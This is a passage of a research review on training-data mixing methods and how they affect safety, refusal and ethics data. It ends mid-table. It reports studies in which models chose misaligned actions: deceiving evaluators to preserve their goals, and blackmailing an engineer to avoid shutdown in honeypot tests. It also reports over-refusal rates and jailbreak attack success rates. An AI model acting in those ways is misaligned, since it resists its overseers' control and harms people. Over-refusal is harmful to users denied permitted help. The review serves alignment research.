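AutoMixAlign has two versions. The reweighting version, AMA-R, draws equally from all datasets and multiplies each dataset's contribution to the training objective by its weight. The resampling version, AMA-S, draws more examples from datasets with higher weights. AMA-S uses less computation when the weights are uneven, because AMA-R then processes many low-weight examples that barely affect the model.

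Both versions keep an internal weight qᵢ for each dataset. The published updates, before rescaling, are

- AMA-R: qᵢ ← qᵢ · exp(Eᵢ)
- AMA-S: qᵢ ← qᵢ · exp(Eᵢ/qᵢ)

The weight used in training is then wᵢ = (1 − c) · qᵢ + c/k, where k is the number of datasets and c is 0.1. This smoothing toward uniform weights gives each of three datasets at least 3.3% of the total, compared with DoReMi's minimum of 0.0045% on The Pile.

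Dividing by qᵢ makes AMA-S much less extreme than AMA-R. If excess losses stayed constant, AMA-R would keep moving weight to the dataset with the largest excess loss, while AMA-S would settle where all the ratios Eᵢ/qᵢ are equal, making its internal weights proportional to the excess losses. The table gives an example with three invented excess losses.

| | Helpfulness | Coding | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
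| Excess loss | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Long-run weight, AMA-R | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Long-run weight, AMA-S | 59.6% | 31.5% | 9.0% |

A dataset with a low weight also regains weight faster under AMA-S. If its internal weight is 1% and its excess loss is 0.05, one update multiplies that weight by 1.05 under AMA-R and by 148 under AMA-S, before rescaling.

Corrado and colleagues prove that AMA-S approaches the lowest achievable worst-case loss, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. Sagawa and colleagues' earlier proof for group DRO implies the same rate for AMA-R. Both results cover only convex problems, so, like the proof for GRAPE, they don't apply to plateaus.

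The AMA-S proof also differs from the method used in the experiments. It uses ordinary losses instead of excess losses and sets c to 0.5. Its step size is 1/(4k), which is 1/12 for three datasets, while the experiments used 1.

### Why specialists help on a plateau

A general reference model may train on too little harmlessness data to learn from it. Suppose a skill appears after 20,000 harmlessness examples, and harmlessness data makes up 5% of a 100,000-example training run. The general model trains on 5,000 harmlessness examples and stays on the plateau. A specialist model that makes three passes over 10,000 harmlessness examples trains on 30,000 and can get past the plateau, if repeated examples count as much as new ones.

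If the specialist's loss is then 0.30 and the generalist's is still 0.69, the excess loss is 0.39 and the weight on harmlessness data tends to rise. The excess loss would be about zero if it were measured against the general model instead.

Results from Gu and colleagues strengthen this argument. In their experiments, a domain whose share of the data was below a threshold could remain unlearned however long the run was, whereas a specialist's dataset has a share of 100%. Corrado and colleagues did not test a skill with a known plateau, so this advantage remains an inference from the method.

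### When the specialist is a poor standard

If the specialist is stuck on the same plateau, the excess loss is again close to zero. The weight floor then helps little, because the generalist still samples harmlessness examples but their clipped loss is near zero, so they barely change the model. AutoMixAlign is riskier here than DoReMi, whose final model learns from every example it draws.

A specialist can also fail to learn some of its data. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), two models trained with DPO on conflicting preferences increasingly favored the majority's preferred responses but got worse on the minority's. Such a specialist would have a reasonable average loss but set a poor standard for the minority examples, so AutoMixAlign would not push the generalist to learn them.

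An overfitted specialist causes the opposite problem. Its stored losses are measured on the examples it trained on, so they may be low because it memorized them. The generalist would then appear to be far behind on that dataset, and the mixing method would keep shifting weight to the dataset from the others. Mindermann and colleagues avoided this in their work on example selection by training the reference model on held-out data.

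Even a low loss on new examples doesn't guarantee safe behavior. DPO rewards a larger gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, and this gap can grow while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to harmful answers. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses outside the training pairs. The effect was strongest when the two responses in a pair were similar, and removing such pairs largely prevented it. AutoMixAlign would still use a specialist damaged in this way as its standard.

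Stopping at the specialist's loss can protect benchmark performance. When Corrado and colleagues removed the clipping from AMA-S, the generalist's loss on coding data fell below the specialist's within half a pass, and its score on one coding benchmark dropped from 55.76% to 48.56%. They attribute this drop to overfitting. But a specialist's performance is not always the best achievable. In the experiment with three datasets, AMA-R beat every specialist on both helpfulness benchmarks and on one of the two coding benchmarks.

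### Results with harmlessness data

All the experiments started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The harmlessness data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains response pairs labeled for harmlessness. Toxigen, a hate speech benchmark, measures harmlessness as the percentage of responses that are not toxic. IFEval and AlpacaEval measure helpfulness, and MBPP and HumanEval measure coding. "Standard" pools all the data, "standard uniform" draws equally from each dataset, and model averaging takes the mean of the specialist models' parameters.

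The first experiment combined PKU-SafeRLHF with UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Toxigen | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.60 | 35.30 | 8.64 | 31.85 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 36.10 | 42.51 | 17.59 | 32.07 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 100.00 | 29.02 | 6.66 | 45.23 |
| Standard | 99.99 | 41.22 | 6.90 | 49.37 |
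| Standard uniform | 99.93 | 44.18 | 15.51 | 53.21 |
| Model averaging | 99.96 | 39.37 | 12.21 | 50.51 |
| AMA-R | 99.74 | 44.55 | 16.21 | 53.50 |
| AMA-S | 99.99 | 44.55 | 16.88 | 53.81 |

Every way of combining the two datasets scored above 99.7% on Toxigen, so the scores were hardly useful for comparing them. AMA-S averaged only 0.6 points higher than mixing the datasets in equal shares, and Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model per method. But the harmlessness data was clearly necessary, because training on helpfulness data alone lowered the Toxigen score from 51.60% to 36.10%.

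The second experiment combined PKU-SafeRLHF with Chatbot Arena 2024, for helpfulness, and CodeUltraFeedback, for coding.

| Model | Toxigen | MBPP | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.60 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 35.30 | 8.64 | 39.18 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 69.77 | 44.60 | 50.61 | 43.44 | 16.05 | 44.89 |
| Coding specialist | 76.31 | 52.16 | 57.32 | 35.86 | 9.93 | 46.31 |
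| Harmlessness specialist | 100.00 | 48.56 | 50.61 | 29.02 | 6.66 | 46.97 |
| Standard | 99.91 | 50.00 | 54.88 | 38.63 | 11.32 | 50.95 |
| Standard uniform | 99.99 | 27.70 | 37.80 | 47.50 | 11.78 | 44.96 |
| Model averaging | 96.70 | 52.16 | 53.66 | 42.70 | 12.28 | 51.50 |
| AMA-R | 95.91 | 54.32 | 55.49 | 48.43 | 17.77 | 54.38 |
| AMA-S | 99.80 | 55.76 | 53.66 | 43.62 | 13.04 | 53.18 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.42%" is the difference in percentage points between the averages of AMA-R (54.38) and standard uniform (44.96) in this table. Most of that gain comes from the two coding benchmarks, where standard uniform did very badly. AMA-R led ordinary pooling by 3.43 points.

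AMA-R's main gain came with a loss in harmlessness. It gave toxic responses 4.09% of the time, compared with 0.01% for standard uniform. AMA-S had a somewhat lower average than AMA-R but gave toxic responses only 0.20% of the time.

These scores don't show whether the models refuse dangerous requests, because Toxigen doesn't test this. They also don't measure needless refusals, although *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that adding safety data can make a model "over safe".

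### Did harmlessness data gain weight?

Corrado and colleagues plot the sampling share of harmlessness data in only one experiment. That experiment combined 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF with ten copies of a 250-example coding set, each treated as a separate dataset. With 11 datasets, equal sampling drew only 9% of examples from the harmlessness data, or about 1,136 in one pass. AMA-S quickly raised that share, and the model trained with it scored almost 100% on Toxigen. AMA-R always sampled equally, and its model scored at most 90%.

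The experiment shows that AMA-S can correct the share of harmlessness data when it is too small. But Corrado and colleagues designed the experiment to expose the weakness of equal sampling, and harmlessness data made up 80% of the examples. A small safety dataset among large helpfulness datasets would be more worrying.

The paper does not report the harmlessness weights for the two main experiments. In a run without harmlessness data, AMA-S first shifted weight toward helpfulness, which had the larger excess loss, then back toward coding as the gap narrowed. The paper also tests fixed weights on the three-dataset mixture.

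| Weights | AMA-R average | AMA-R Toxigen | AMA-S average | AMA-S Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 54.38 | 95.91 | 53.18 | 99.80 |
| Fixed and equal | 52.61 | 99.54 | 52.05 | 99.80 |
| Fixed at the AMA-S run's average | 54.09 | 99.47 | 50.70 | 99.99 |
| Adaptive, no clipping | 52.61 | 96.59 | 51.42 | 99.84 |

Both AMA-R runs with adaptive weights scored about three points lower on Toxigen than the runs with fixed weights. Most likely, AMA-R reduced the harmlessness weight below one third for much of the run, as its update would do if the generalist matched the harmlessness specialist's loss early. If so, matching that loss was not enough to match the specialist's perfect Toxigen score.

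### Setting safety weights by behavior

Two studies from 2026 adjust the influence of safety data according to the model's behavior. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a minimum probability of refusal for every harmful prompt and a maximum for every harmless one. Each training example has its own multiplier, which grows while the model misses the threshold and shrinks once the model meets it. If the model keeps missing a threshold by 0.2 and the step size is 1, the multiplier reaches 10 after 50 updates. Safety examples therefore gain influence when progress on them plateaus, although a multiplier cannot help if the gradient is zero. Mislabeled examples would also gain influence, so an optional version relaxes thresholds that are too hard to meet.

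With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model refused all harmful test prompts, and its helpfulness score fell by 5%. Methods that applied one multiplier to the average lowered helpfulness by 9% at the same refusal rate. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.09 with separate multipliers, compared with 0.31 for a single adaptive multiplier.

*MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) varies the share of safety data in the training mixture. An automated agent reads a model's test failures and chooses the next mixture of safety conversations, harmless requests that look risky, and general instructions. Each of the five rounds uses 1 million tokens and restarts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the effects of cutting a type of data by mistake do not carry over into the next model's parameters.

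The agent reduced the safety share from 50% to 40% and then 35%, giving most of the difference to the harmless requests that look risky. Meanwhile, the safety score rose from 3.23 to 4.67 out of 5. The share does not explain the whole improvement, because the last three rounds all used 35% and scored 4.46, 3.97 and 4.67. Those rounds differed in which examples the agent chose within each dataset.

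In outside tests, MOSAIC's final model was safer than the original but still vulnerable. One type of multi-turn attack succeeded 63% of the time, down from 91%. The same attack succeeded 17% of the time against a model trained on a random mixture, but that model refused 36% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 9% for MOSAIC's model.

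## Refusal and ethics data: quantity, loss and behaviour

AutoMixAlign can shift weight toward harmlessness data because that data forms a separate dataset. Most of the text about right and wrong in a model's training data is scattered through the web pages, novels, court opinions and philosophy papers used in pretraining, so a mixing method has no weight for it. Even when developers collect refusals or ethics text as a domain, the loss on that domain may be a poor predictor of how the finished model behaves.

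### Where the data enter training

Developers add purpose-made safety data at several stages. The table gives examples from recent work.

| Stage | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Documents about AI systems that behave well | 5 billion tokens added to 500 billion |
| Between pretraining and fine-tuning | Documents explaining a model's intended values | 41 million tokens |
| Instruction tuning | Safety conversations, including refusals | 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations (7%) |
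| Preference training | Safety examples with a better and a worse response | 26,000 of 270,000 pairs (10%) |
| Later fine-tuning for a particular task | Safety examples that preserve earlier training | 10% of examples |

The document figure comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026). The other three come from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which took its fine-tuning mixtures from the open model OLMo 3.

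Broad pretraining mixtures rarely have a domain for ethics. SlimPajama has none, and the closest match in The Pile is the small PhilPapers domain. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) started from a corpus of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, which also had no ethics domain.

A mixing method can change the amount of refusal and ethics text only by changing the weight of the domain that contains it. Suppose 0.5% of web text deals with ethics. If a method cuts web text from 60% of the mixture to 30%, this ethics text falls from 0.30% of the mixture to 0.15%, regardless of the model's loss on it.

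### Refusals that look finished

Even if refusals have their own domain, loss-driven mixing may not give it a suitable weight. Refusals are often formulaic, so once one has begun, the rest is easy to predict, but whether the model refuses at all depends mostly on the first few tokens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a refusal is 40 tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0, and each of the other 39 tokens has a loss of 0.05. The average loss is 0.12, although the model would almost always comply with the request. Raising the first token's probability to 95% would make the model refuse almost every time, but the average loss would fall only to 0.05.

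Hard cases are also a minority in many safety datasets. When Fang and colleagues had models write safety-related prompts and answer them, typically fewer than 10% of the answers were unsafe. If 10% of a domain's refusals are like the unlearned one above and 90% are like the learned one, the average loss is 0.057, compared with 0.050 if the model had learned them all. ODM would give such a domain little weight because its loss is low, and ADO would do the same because its loss has stopped falling.

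The closest measurement comes from preference training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used DPO to train an earlier version to prefer good refusals to its own harmful answers. It learned to rank nearly all the training pairs correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. In the DPO formula, that margin corresponds to a loss of about 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start. Yet the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts held back from training.

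Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO compares two complete responses supplied to the model, but the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates. AutoMixAlign would accept a model trained this way as a specialist with a low loss.

### Ethical reasoning that small models cannot learn

Weighing one duty against another is probably harder to learn than giving a stock refusal. If a model with 280 million parameters cannot learn to do it, DoReMi's proxy and reference models will stop improving at about the same loss on the text that teaches it, so the large model will get little of that text. Methods that use small trial runs to choose the data mix have the same weakness.

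Gu and colleagues measured size thresholds for facts and simple procedures. It is an assumption that ethical reasoning has a similar threshold. Maini and colleagues found that text about morality improved the safety of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so at least some of the benefit does not require a very large model. But their model was six times the size of DoReMi's proxy, and they measured behavior, not excess loss.

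Raw loss would do better in this case, because ODM keeps the text's share of the mix high if it stays hard to predict. However, developers often generate moral education text with another language model, and such text may be easy to predict even when its lesson is hard to apply. Its low loss would then make the lesson look already learned, as with formulaic refusals.

### Rare text inside a large domain

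When ethics text is part of a web domain, the domain's average loss hides the loss on that text, as it does for other rare skills. Even a small amount of text can have a large effect on behavior. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. For some models, they added AI-written documents, about 1% of the training data, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what its developers would want), such as deceiving evaluators to preserve its own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

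| Training text | Questions that the documents cover | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The gap between models trained on ordinary and aligned text remained after identical fine-tuning. With a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set of questions were 34% for ordinary text and 9% for aligned text. The questions are simple two-way choices, and training was too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs with other random seeds. Even so, the effect is far larger than average loss on web text could be expected to reflect.

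Filtering out text about AI required a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. A topic can therefore be fairly common and still have no weight of its own for a mixing method to adjust.

The next table sets out which signals each problem affects and how much of the argument rests on measurement.

| Problem | Signals affected | Signals less affected | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
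| Refusals look finished | Raw loss; learning speed; excess loss once both models know the wording | Refusal rates measured directly | Near-perfect preference training can leave behavior unchanged | The loss on refusals falls early, and the method then cuts their weight |
| Small models cannot learn ethical reasoning | Excess loss with a small reference model; small trial runs; learning speed | Raw loss; excess loss against a specialist that has the skill | Facts and simple procedures have size thresholds | Ethical reasoning has one too |
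| Rare text vanishes in an average | Every signal averaged over the whole domain | Tests of the behavior used as the target | About 1% of the text can strongly change a model's choices | A loss-driven method would miss the benefit |

With ADO, a cut could also set off the feedback loop in which less data prolongs the plateau.

### How much safety data is enough?

Fine-tuning a model on a harmless task, such as mathematics, can weaken its refusals. Fang and colleagues tested whether mixing in safety data prevents this. Developers rarely release their original safety data, so the team's method, GR-SAP, has the model generate its own prompts and answers. A separate guard model flags unsafe answers, and GR-SAP replaces them with safe ones.

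Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on five tasks, with safety data making up 10% of the examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the tasks, for GR-SAP and two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails.

| Safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |
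| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |

A 10% share was enough to preserve safety, and it usually lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mistral was an exception on a pronoun test, where its accuracy fell from 82% to 73%.

The choice of examples mattered as much as their share. When Llama 3 trained on its own answers without corrections, 5.91% of its responses were harmful, hardly better than with no safety data. Filtering the prompts and removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, while rewriting those answers instead lowered it to 0.58%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the small group of prompts that the model got wrong. GR-SAP samples these hard cases and the easy ones equally where it has enough of them, which a domain weight cannot do.

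More safety data sometimes led to more harmful responses. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30%, harmful responses from Llama 3 on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on school mathematics. They suspect that the additional data introduced noise. Their theoretical bound on the loss of safety does not predict this increase. One of its terms is proportional to (1 − r)/r, where r is the share of safety data, and falls by almost three quarters between 10% and 30%.

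### When more data makes safety worse

BeaverTails data made Llama 3 less safe even at a share of 1%. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on seven tasks and measured its attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response. Without safety data, the average rate was 20.24%. Adding one randomly chosen BeaverTails example for every 100 task examples raised it to 59.23%, while adding Aegis data in the same proportion lowered it to 7.50%.

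On the mathematics task, adding more BeaverTails data made safety even worse. A small amount of Aegis data helped, but adding more sometimes made safety worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to noisy examples in BeaverTails and the limited coverage of the Aegis examples. They also found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal.

DataRx chooses examples that teach a model something it lacks. It compares the model's internal activations for its own answer to a harmful prompt with those for the safe answer in the dataset, and picks the examples where the safe answer shows a much stronger refusal pattern. With the same amount of BeaverTails data, this selection lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 59.23% to 13.70%.

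A simpler experiment supports the idea. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired every prompt with the same refusal sentence. In all three models tested, training on the answered prompts produced lower attack success rates than training on the refused ones. Since the target text was the same, the difference came from the prompts.

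The effect of quantity is easier to isolate when the safety examples stay the same. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. More general data preserved more of the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. The table shows results for 12,000 general examples and for safety data alone. Its attacks come from WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, and its MMLU scores measure general knowledge.

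| Training data | Llama 3.1: attack success | Llama 3.1: MMLU | Qwen2.5: attack success | Qwen2.5: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.30% | 54.48% | 40.05% | 70.43% |
| Safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34% | 0.05% | 67.22% |
| Safety data and 12,000 general examples | 15.30% | 63.41% | 16.25% | 68.84% |

Training on safety data alone almost eliminated successful attacks, but Llama 3.1 then scored far below chance on MMLU. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions, which probably explains much of the drop in score.

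The best share also depends on how developers update the model. When Mou and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter on the safety data, with no general data, Llama 3.1 achieved nearly all of the safety gain and lost little knowledge, with an attack success rate of 0.45% and an MMLU score of 53.49%.

### Over-refusal in Manacá

Menezes and colleagues increased their refusal examples to 1,539 but kept the general examples at 200, so general data fell from about 49% of the safety-tuning mixture to 10.6%. The model then refused all the harmful test prompts, but its over-refusal rate nearly doubled to 50%. After they raised the general examples to 1,700 and almost doubled the examples of helpful answers to sensitive requests, over-refusal fell to 11.8%.

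They then varied only the amount of general data, holding the refusals and helpful answers constant. These are some of the results, converted into numbers of prompts.

| Share of general data | Harmful prompts refused, out of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Over-refusal fell substantially between the 10% and 40% shares. The increase at 60% was two prompts, and Menezes and colleagues trained only one model at each share, so the increase may be due to chance. In a larger test, their final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

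Too large a share of safety data can therefore do harm, as can too small a share. The harm may be needless refusals, lost abilities or, in GR-SAP, more harmful responses. These studies do not identify one correct share. In the final Manacá mixture, refusals made up 44% of a short training stage that followed 291,223 ordinary instructions, whereas GR-SAP's 10% is a share of the data for a new task.

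### Training success and wider behavior

Even when a model has clearly learned from its safety data, what it learned may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this with "honeypot" tests, which give a model an opportunity to do something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4.

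The first dataset contained about 10,000 conversations resembling the tests, and the assistant resisted the temptation in all of them. Training on it reduced the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values in its answers, the rate fell to about 3%, and enlarging that dataset from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behavior.

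Another dataset contained ethical advice conversations, in which the user faced a dilemma and the assistant helped them think it through. The dataset had only 3 million tokens and looked quite different from the honeypot tests, yet training on it matched the result of training on the 85-million-token dataset. The model trained on it also did best in the separate audits.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Two datasets of similar size on the same subject can therefore have very different effects.

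Kutasov and colleagues measured behavior but not the loss on each dataset, so their study does not show how a loss-driven method would have weighted the data. It does weaken the case for using success on familiar examples as a guide to weighting the data, and a validation loss on a refusal domain measures, at best, how well a model predicts new examples of the same kind.

Li and colleagues provide a cleaner example of this limit. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents about a model's values. One set explained that the model prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, and the other that it prefers them because of their connection with America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements about cheese. One model came to favor affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the other favored pro-American positions in politics. The fine-tuning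 data was consistent with both sets of values, so fitting it well could not determine which set a model would adopt.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to honeypot tests. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended values, then on examples of good behavior. The model's misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5%. Training on the examples alone, even with written reasoning, left the rate at 48%. With the documents, the model needed about one fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. On Qwen3-32B, however, training on a large number of examples with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents.

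Maini and colleagues found a similar difference between immediate and lasting success. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, then instruction-tuned them all on data that included about 10% refusals. At that point, attacks almost never succeeded against any of the models. Differences in how often attacks succeeded appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

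| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten versions of harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

The moral education texts explain why certain requests are harmful, in the style of articles and educational websites. Maini and colleagues credit them with the largest gain, but their own figures show a larger gain from refusals (8.5 points, compared with 5.1). Both gains were measured with the earlier additions already in the data, so the experiment does not show what either kind of data would do alone. None of the difference would have appeared in a test taken straight after instruction tuning.

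### Why neglect in pretraining may matter little

There is a good case that loss-driven mixing poses little danger to refusals, because models seem to learn them from few examples. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used DPO on about 2,000 examples and lowered attack success rates by 10–30%. The training cost about $3 for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and $20 for models of 70 billion or more. The improvement extended to topics and types of attack not in the training data. However, these models had already gone through safety training, so the result shows only how cheaply developers can strengthen existing refusals.

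Values data can also work when added late. Tice and colleagues added their documents only in the last 1% of base training, using 500 million tokens instead of about 5.5 billion. After fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. If a mixing method included too little of this text early on, developers could apparently recover most of the benefit by adding it at the end.

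Developers also tend to set the later mixtures by hand. Tice and colleagues used fine-tuning data with fixed quantities of safety examples, and the quantities in Manacá and GR-SAP were also fixed. Because no algorithm adjusts the share of safety examples, a flat loss cannot reduce it, and the feedback loop does not arise.

This argument is strong for refusals but weaker for the wider ethical content of pretraining. Maini and colleagues' results suggest that late refusal training can wear off when the base model lacks support for it. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that a model's size and family strongly influenced how well it responded to safety training, which they take as a sign that pretraining choices matter. The late documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment also worked on a base model already trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, including any ethical content it contained.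 The experiment does not show whether they would work as well after a mixing method had removed much of that content.

### The missing test

The DoReMi, ODM, ADO and RegMix papers evaluate mixtures by loss and general benchmarks, not by refusals or misaligned choices. Chen and colleagues suggest in their survey that a narrow or biased pretraining mixture may complicate later safety training, but they cite no experiment for this. AutoMixAlign measures harmlessness, but it mixes preference data after pretraining. These papers are only part of the literature, but none of them tests how loss-driven pretraining mixtures affect safety behavior, so any effect remains an inference.

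To test this directly, researchers would pretrain models of the same size on a fixed mixture and on mixtures chosen by DoReMi, ODM and ADO. Ethics text would be a separate domain in one set of runs and part of the web domain in another. The researchers would then give all the models the same safety training and fine-tune them on a harmless task. They would record the ethics domain's weight and loss throughout, and measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and misaligned choices at the end. This would take a lot of computing time, since each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for training AI models.

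## Safeguards, and the case for fixed mixtures

Until someone runs such a test, developers who want to protect a slowly learned skill must rely on indirect evidence. The simplest safeguard is a fixed mixture, which avoids the feedback loop. It gives up whatever an adaptive method would have gained, but several comparisons suggest that this gain is often small.

### What a fixed mixture gives up

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared stratified sampling, which gives every domain an equal share, with five methods for choosing a mixture. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama domains, from pairs such as GitHub and C4 to all seven domains. Each method could use up to ten extra training runs to find its mixture. The table gives the change in average test perplexity compared with equal shares, so negative numbers are improvements. The last row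 is their own method, Aioli.

| Method | Combinations improved, out of 6 | Best change | Worst change | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-it | 5 | −0.73 | +0.55 | One per domain |
| Grid search | 4 | −0.65 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Data mixing laws | 4 | −0.64 | +1.64 | 10 |
| DoReMi | 3 | −0.39 | +6.90 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 | −0.68 | +1.84 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | 0 |

No existing method beat equal shares every time. Perplexity with equal shares ranged from 16.5 to 47.2. The best improvements over that were below 3%, while DoReMi's worst result was about 17% worse. The average counts every domain equally, which favors equal shares. The runs were also very short, roughly 80 million tokens for two or three domains and 650 million for all seven, so few skills that emerge late could have appeared.

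To explain the uneven results, Chen and colleagues wrote the online methods' assumptions in a common form:

Lᵢ(next) = Lᵢ(now) − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ wⱼ.

Here Aᵢⱼ is the effect of training on domain j on the loss in domain i. The formula fitted real training runs well, but the methods often used poor values for A. DoReMi, for example, assumes that training on one domain has no effect on any other.

Aioli estimates A during training. In a test phase at the start of each round, the model trains for short intervals on mostly one domain at a time, in random order. After each interval, Aioli measures the validation loss on every domain. After the test phase, it multiplies the share of each domain j by the exponential of a constant times Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ and trains on the new mixture for the rest of the round. Aioli improved perplexity by 0.27 on average.

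A second experiment used mixtures chosen from shortened runs, as developers with limited compute might do. With all seven domains, the mixture chosen by data mixing laws gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares, so a fixed mixture chosen from short trials can be much worse than equal shares, which need no trials. Letting Aioli adjust the same mixture during the full run lowered perplexity from 37.7 to 25.7.

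Aioli does not detect plateaus. If training briefly on one domain does not lower the loss on any domain, Aioli estimates that domain's effect as about zero and reduces its share. But the test phases give every domain a minimum share. If they take up 10% of training and there are seven domains, each domain gets at least 1.4% of the tokens.

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) also found that a simple fixed mixture did well, using models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters trained on up to 110 billion tokens. The best of nine existing mixtures was UniMax, which uses only token counts. It keeps the datasets' shares as equal as possible without repeating any dataset more than a set number of times. UniMax beat DoReMi and ODM both when data were plentiful and when the experiment simulated a long run that had to repeat small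 datasets.

The limit on repetition can keep a small domain's share very low in a long run. Wikipedia has 3.7 billion tokens in the collection that Held and colleagues used. It can make up at most 3.7% of a 100-billion-token run if one pass is allowed, and at most 0.46% of a 1.6-trillion-token run if two are allowed. A 5% share of the longer run would require about 22 passes over Wikipedia. UniMax avoids this repetition but carries the same risk for small domains as Olmix's cap.

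Held and colleagues also found that ODM's code omits the factor in the published formula that pushes the shares toward equality. ODM's first author confirmed that the reported experiments used this code. ODM therefore favored high-loss domains more strongly in those experiments than the formula implies.

A fixed mixture can also reflect how useful each dataset is. Held and colleagues' own method, UtiliMax, trains a small model on each dataset alone and measures its performance on benchmark tasks. It then favors the more useful datasets but penalizes concentrating on a few of them. UtiliMax was up to 10.6 times as compute-efficient as manually chosen mixtures. Like AutoMixAlign's specialists, the single-dataset models are more likely to get past a plateau than a model trained on a mixture, although they may still be too small to do so.

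Another version, which asks an existing language model to judge samples from each dataset, worked about as well with about 1/200 of the compute. The judgments do not depend on the loss of the model being trained, so a plateau in that loss cannot lower them. However, the judging model may miss the value of a dataset.

### Two comparisons from DataFlex

Some evidence favors loss-driven mixtures. In the DataFlex pretraining experiments, Liang and colleagues compared DoReMi and ODM with a fixed natural mixture. The table gives losses for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (lower is better).

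| Training tokens and test text | Fixed natural | DoReMi | ODM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion: all domains | 4.217 | 4.134 | 4.244 |
| 6 billion: CommonCrawl web pages | 4.278 | 4.108 | 4.326 |
| 6 billion: GitHub | 2.640 | 3.420 | 2.704 |
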